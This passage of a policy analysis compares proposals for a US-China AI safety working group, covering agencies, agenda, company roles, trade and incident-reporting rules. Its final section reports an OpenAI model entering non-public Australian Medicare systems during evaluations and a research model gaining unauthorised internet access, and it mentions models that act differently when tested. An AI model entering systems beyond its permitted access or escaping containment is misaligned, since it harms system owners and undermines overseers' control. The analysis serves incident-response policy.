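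The most ambitious plan is *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published before the September talks. "Pacing" means deliberately moderating the speed of AI development so that safety research can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support international efforts to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The think tank proposed a regular working group on pacing of officials, scientists, companies and independent safety groups. It also proposed an "AI red phone", a joint definition of a genuine security threat, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement by the two presidents.

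The governments agreed on an incident channel later that month, but neither has announced a group on pacing. Such a group would discuss limits, which a joint technical working group does not do. The working group could still supply facts that any agreement on pacing would need, such as whether both countries' tests detect the same dangerous abilities.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from June 2026, focuses more on the two bureaucracies than on the agenda. It argues that in both countries authority lies with people who cannot test AI models rather than with those who can, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". It expects a layered arrangement to emerge over one to two years or more. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, security officials and diplomats would supervise those bodies, and the governments would agree on a few narrow measures,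 starting with hacking and biological misuse.

### Chinese designs

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes a joint technical working group by name. The group would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, incident reports and responsible ways to publish models. The relevant agencies would each name an emergency contact before building a crisis hotline. Xiao also suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both governments consider unacceptable.

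Xiao wants experts to meet online or in third countries, so that they can disagree openly without worrying that taking part will make it harder to travel. Most American plans do not address this practical concern. Xiao also criticises Beijing because it had not published a clear agenda by early September, leaving Americans to propose most of the topics.

Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao proposes a much longer list of topics. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) would add employment, education, climate forecasting and ethics to the discussion of dangerous models. On military matters, however, Sun would have officials stick to general principles for now and leave the details to scholars, think tanks and retired officers.

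Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) suggests that a two-country channel should handle emergencies, misuse of models, military AI and the risk that one government misreads the other, but it does not design a working group. Other countries would join in deciding how to share AI's benefits. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the centre that published the paper, also wants exchanges limited to agreed high-risk subjects, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

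| Design | Members | Host agency | Main tasks | Companies | Military questions | First product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Delegations with technical staff | Not named | Share test standards and incident information | Not specified | Naval drones, nuclear launch | A way to exchange existing standards |
| Godek and Elmgren | Technical officials, companies, cyber specialists | Each government appoints a lead | Definitions, information, warnings, reviews | In the subgroups | Hacking included, the rest left to defence channels | Definitions and warning procedures |
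| MacCarthy and Schonander | Senior officials and agency specialists | Key agencies, none chosen | Compare ways to assess and reduce risk | No seat | Not on the initial list | Shared understanding of a few risks |
| Center for American Progress | Officials, scientists, companies, safety groups | Treasury leads for the US | Explore pacing | Members | Not specified | Red phone and definition of a security threat |
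| Asia Society | Testing bodies, supervised by officials | No obvious host | Evaluation and narrow risk reduction | Supply expertise | For arms control officials | Measures on hacking and biology |
| Xiao | Technical experts | Relevant agencies | Compare tests, reports and release practices | Advise officials | Outside the working group | Emergency contacts |
| Sun | Officials, with private experts in support | Not named | Risks, jobs, climate, ethics | Not specified | Principles only | Risk categories that other countries can accept |
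| Fudan University | Government teams | Trade officials | Crisis communication, misuse, emergencies | Not specified | Included | A regular channel on risk |

### Who would come from Washington?

The Treasury leads the talks but has little experience with AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the American government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI all voluntarily let it evaluate advanced models, but it can't stop a release. Its position has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations, but it had resumed by late July, when its assessment of Kimi K3 appeared.

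Its rivals are more powerful or more secretive. The National Security Agency (NSA) both attacks and defends computer networks, so it has strong reasons to want a say in when companies release models that are good at hacking. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity from the White House, has tried to take the lead on frontier models. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have tested, in top-secret facilities, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

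Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction might be the most manageable early subject, because neither country wants knowledge of how to make them to spread. The subject is politically harder than this implies, because the Cox Report ended Chinese exchanges in 1999 with the same laboratories that would take part. A member of Congress who learned that laboratory staff were meeting Chinese experts again would bring up the report.

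President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 moved some of the work to the security agencies. They are to work with CAISI to develop a classified test of advanced hacking ability, and use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The test is secret because a published threshold might reveal what American hackers can do, or what American defenders can't stop. The process largely leaves out biological risks and models that escape control.

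The order describes the review as voluntary, but the Center for American Progress calls the result a secret licensing system in practice. Both may be accurate, since a company can find it hard to refuse a government that has already used export controls to take a competitor's model off the market.

The secrecy would prevent American experts from telling a joint group what score would make the US government consider a model dangerous. The two sides could instead choose a separate threshold on a public test. ExploitBench would be an obvious candidate, since CAISI and Z.ai have both used it on GLM-5.3.

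### Who would come from Beijing?

In China, too, many agencies claim a role, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the strongest regulatory position, because companies that offer generative AI to the public must register with it and pass a security assessment. Elmgren and Koh therefore suggest pairing it with the foreign ministry, opposite CAISI and the State Department. The CAC is also close to Cai Qi, President Xi's chief of staff, so its warnings could reach the top quickly. But much of its work concerns online information and public opinion, which is poor preparation for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

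The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad but can't give orders to the industry ministry, the economic planning agency or the military. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in 2024 Beijing seemed to treat the AI talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like its climate talks with Washington. That helps explain why it sent a specialist on America to lead its delegation. The security ministries and the military understand hacking, but inviting them would be as awkward as inviting the NSA.

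CnAISDA is an unusual counterpart for CAISI because it is a network, not an agency, and does not test models itself. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and institutes at Tsinghua University. If CAISI sent CnAISDA a proposed test, one of these members would have to run it, and no ministry would be obliged to act on the result.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the best technical match. It already tests models for extreme risks. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's own. The Beijing Academy also has relevant skills but is on the American Entity List. Another possibility is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose head, Zeng Yi, has advised the United Nations on AI. Asia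 Society says it will treat Zeng's inclusion as a sign of how Beijing is approaching the talks.

Senior politicians could make up for the experts' lack of authority. There were rumours in the summer that Cai Qi might attend the first meeting, but Vice Premier He Lifeng went to New York instead. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine officials of matching rank with real specialists. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could start parallel tests of public models without waiting for either government to reorganise itself. Neither institution can block a release, but a group that only assesses risks doesn't need that power.

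### How much should they discuss?

The argument for a narrow agenda is that specialists can complete it. Singer would begin with methods for testing models for extreme risks and organising red teams. He would bar both sides from explaining how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data and from sharing specialised biological knowledge. An earlier plan, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, warned that talks without common objectives could become another "ritual airing of grievances".

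At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested topics that engineers could discuss, such as how to test for loss of control, how to evaluate models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build an enclosure that a model can't escape. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, saying that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

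Sun makes a reasonable case for including more topics. Climate forecasting and employment are less sensitive than hacking, so officials could cooperate on them even when relations are bad, and other countries would benefit. Xiao similarly considers child protection and employment the easiest areas for the governments to show goodwill.

People who want to slow AI down object that these proposals are too modest. If companies may soon build systems they can't control, comparing test methods won't give anyone more time to prevent it. This is the best argument for putting pacing on the agenda. But on 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and in the following weeks Trump repeatedly resisted joint limits.

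A government dialogue can cover all these subjects by giving them to different people. An engineer who tests models for hacking has no special knowledge of school curricula and would lose time in a discussion of them. It makes more sense for a joint technical working group to stay narrow and for officials to discuss employment or pacing elsewhere.

### Should companies attend?

Companies know the most about their own models, and Singer adds that they can warn officials before a discussion gives away intellectual property or national security information. For instance, if CAISI staff described a safeguard to Chinese experts, an Anthropic engineer might realise that the description also showed how to defeat it.

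But companies also want to sell their models and avoid blame, so they have an interest in describing their own accidents as minor. Before the September talks, the American government reportedly considered asking the two countries' laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress rightly called this insufficient after the summer's break-ins.

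Company attendance would also be politically difficult. American officials have accused Chinese developers of copying American models, while a post from the state broadcaster CCTV attacked Anthropic. The post set two conditions for talks: separating genuine security threats from technological competition, and proving that American rules also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second condition, because it has restricted some American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones from its review. But the review is secret, which makes it weak evidence for Beijing.

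Officials could get most of the benefit of involving companies by using them as witnesses. Engineers would brief their own delegation beforehand and answer questions about a particular model or accident, but they would not help write the group's findings.

### Two countries or more?

Elmgren and Koh defend a two-country channel because the United States and China lead in AI and because fewer participants means fewer competing agendas. Having fewer people to contact is also an advantage in an emergency.

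The opposing case is that it would be unfair for two governments to decide what counts as a dangerous model when many others must live with the decision without having had a say. Third countries may also have useful information, since AI accidents happen there too and they may be the first to notice them. Sun insists that cooperation should not create a "G2", meaning joint leadership of the world by the two powers. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks could eventually grow into a wider network of regulators.

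The Fudan division, in which two countries handle emergencies and many handle shared benefits, is a good starting point, but it doesn't settle who should define the risks. The two governments could publish their draft definitions and invite others to comment, which would require little of them.

### Should trade be part of it?

Fudan's researchers saw advantages in letting trade officials run the AI talks, because those officials already met regularly. They also expected the talks to turn to subjects such as export controls. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why Beijing should help with Washington's safety worries if it gets nothing on export controls, its own main complaint.

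Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", and McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, also wants them kept out of safety talks. If China could get chips by promising better safety, it would have a reason to hold back precautions until it was offered chips for them. MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same principle to Washington, arguing that it should not use safety talks to limit Chinese models' abilities. According to Elmgren and Koh, the best protection against demands for concessions is for both governments to feel about equally threatened.

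The two sides kept chip controls out of the September proposal, as Stanciuc reported. Xiao asks only that neither government impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. Washington could keep all its controls under this request but would have to time new ones better. In November, Washington tightened chip restrictions just before the presidents met.

### Two incidents and three reporting rules

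An incident channel needs a rule for when to use it. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*) looked for working criteria for taking an incident beyond one country and found none. Two incidents at OpenAI show that the wording of such criteria matters a great deal.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public health care in Australia entered what the government says were non-public parts of its statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running exercises to rate its models' performance at the time, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). The company told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*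 (2026).

Some facts are still in dispute. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI says the model saw only overall health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in late September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither side has found evidence that patients' records were accessed.

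The other incident happened inside OpenAI. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began the day Bessent proposed the incident channel to He Lifeng in New York.

Suppose the channel had already existed, and that the research model did no damage outside OpenAI. Three possible rules would have given different results:

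| Rule: report an incident if... | Medicare service | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes harm across a border | Only if unauthorised entry counts as harm, or investigators find damage | No |
| A model gets beyond its developer's control, even without harm | Probably | Yes |
| It threatens national security | Probably not | Washington would have to decide |

The rule about harm is the easiest to defend to the public, but it does not cover the September incident, which may be more important for understanding future models. It also needs to specify which countries it covers. The Medicare model crossed from an American company into an Australian government system, so a rule limited to harm in the United States or China would exclude that incident. If the rule did cover Australia, Washington should presumably warn Canberra before Beijing.

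A loss-of-control rule would catch more early warnings, but its coverage depends heavily on how loss of control is defined. OpenAI was evidently able to stop its research models in September, so on a strict reading of the UN panel's definition it had not lost control. A looser rule could cover any model that exceeded its permitted limits, but officials might then have to report every agent that opened a file outside those limits. A reasonable compromise would be to report only when a model escapes its enclosure or enters someone else's system without permission.

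The national security rule comes from the original American proposal, which Sedensky (2026) described in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The rule would keep trivial reports off the line, but each government would judge its own incidents, and the more an escaped model alarmed US officials, the more reason they might have to keep it secret.

Elmgren and Koh's definition would probably exclude both incidents, because it requires an AI incident to endanger life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. That is a sensible standard for emergency alerts, but it would leave the two governments with few incidents to practise on.

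NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of presentation slides, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents, which suggests a way to use more than one rule. The two governments could keep the incident channel for harm that is happening or imminent, and discuss escapes that did no damage at regular working group meetings. The September pause would then have been on the agenda for the next meeting.

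None of these rules would help if companies didn't report incidents to their own governments. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some losses of control, that New York allows about 72 hours for reporting, and that Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reports. The Australian agency waited 28 times as long as New York's limit, although such limits may start only when a company discovers the incident. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a companion article to the study by Gomez and colleagues, recommends walking through possible incidents to see who could observe what, and when. For Medicare, that would mean asking whether OpenAI's or the Australian server's records could have revealed the entry in June.

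A later IAPS memo recommends that warnings follow a standard written template. For the September incident, Washington might write that a research model had reached the internet, when this happened, that the company had contained it, and that China did not need to act. The message would not reveal how the model worked, but Beijing would learn that OpenAI had an unreleased model capable of escaping. Washington would be more willing to disclose this if it expected Beijing to be as candid about an escape at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

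Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes that the two sides begin with "selective sharing", exchanging limited information about incidents, some of it already public. The Medicare case would suit a first attempt. American and Chinese experts could each classify it from the published facts, compare their answers, and find out whether they would have sent a warning.
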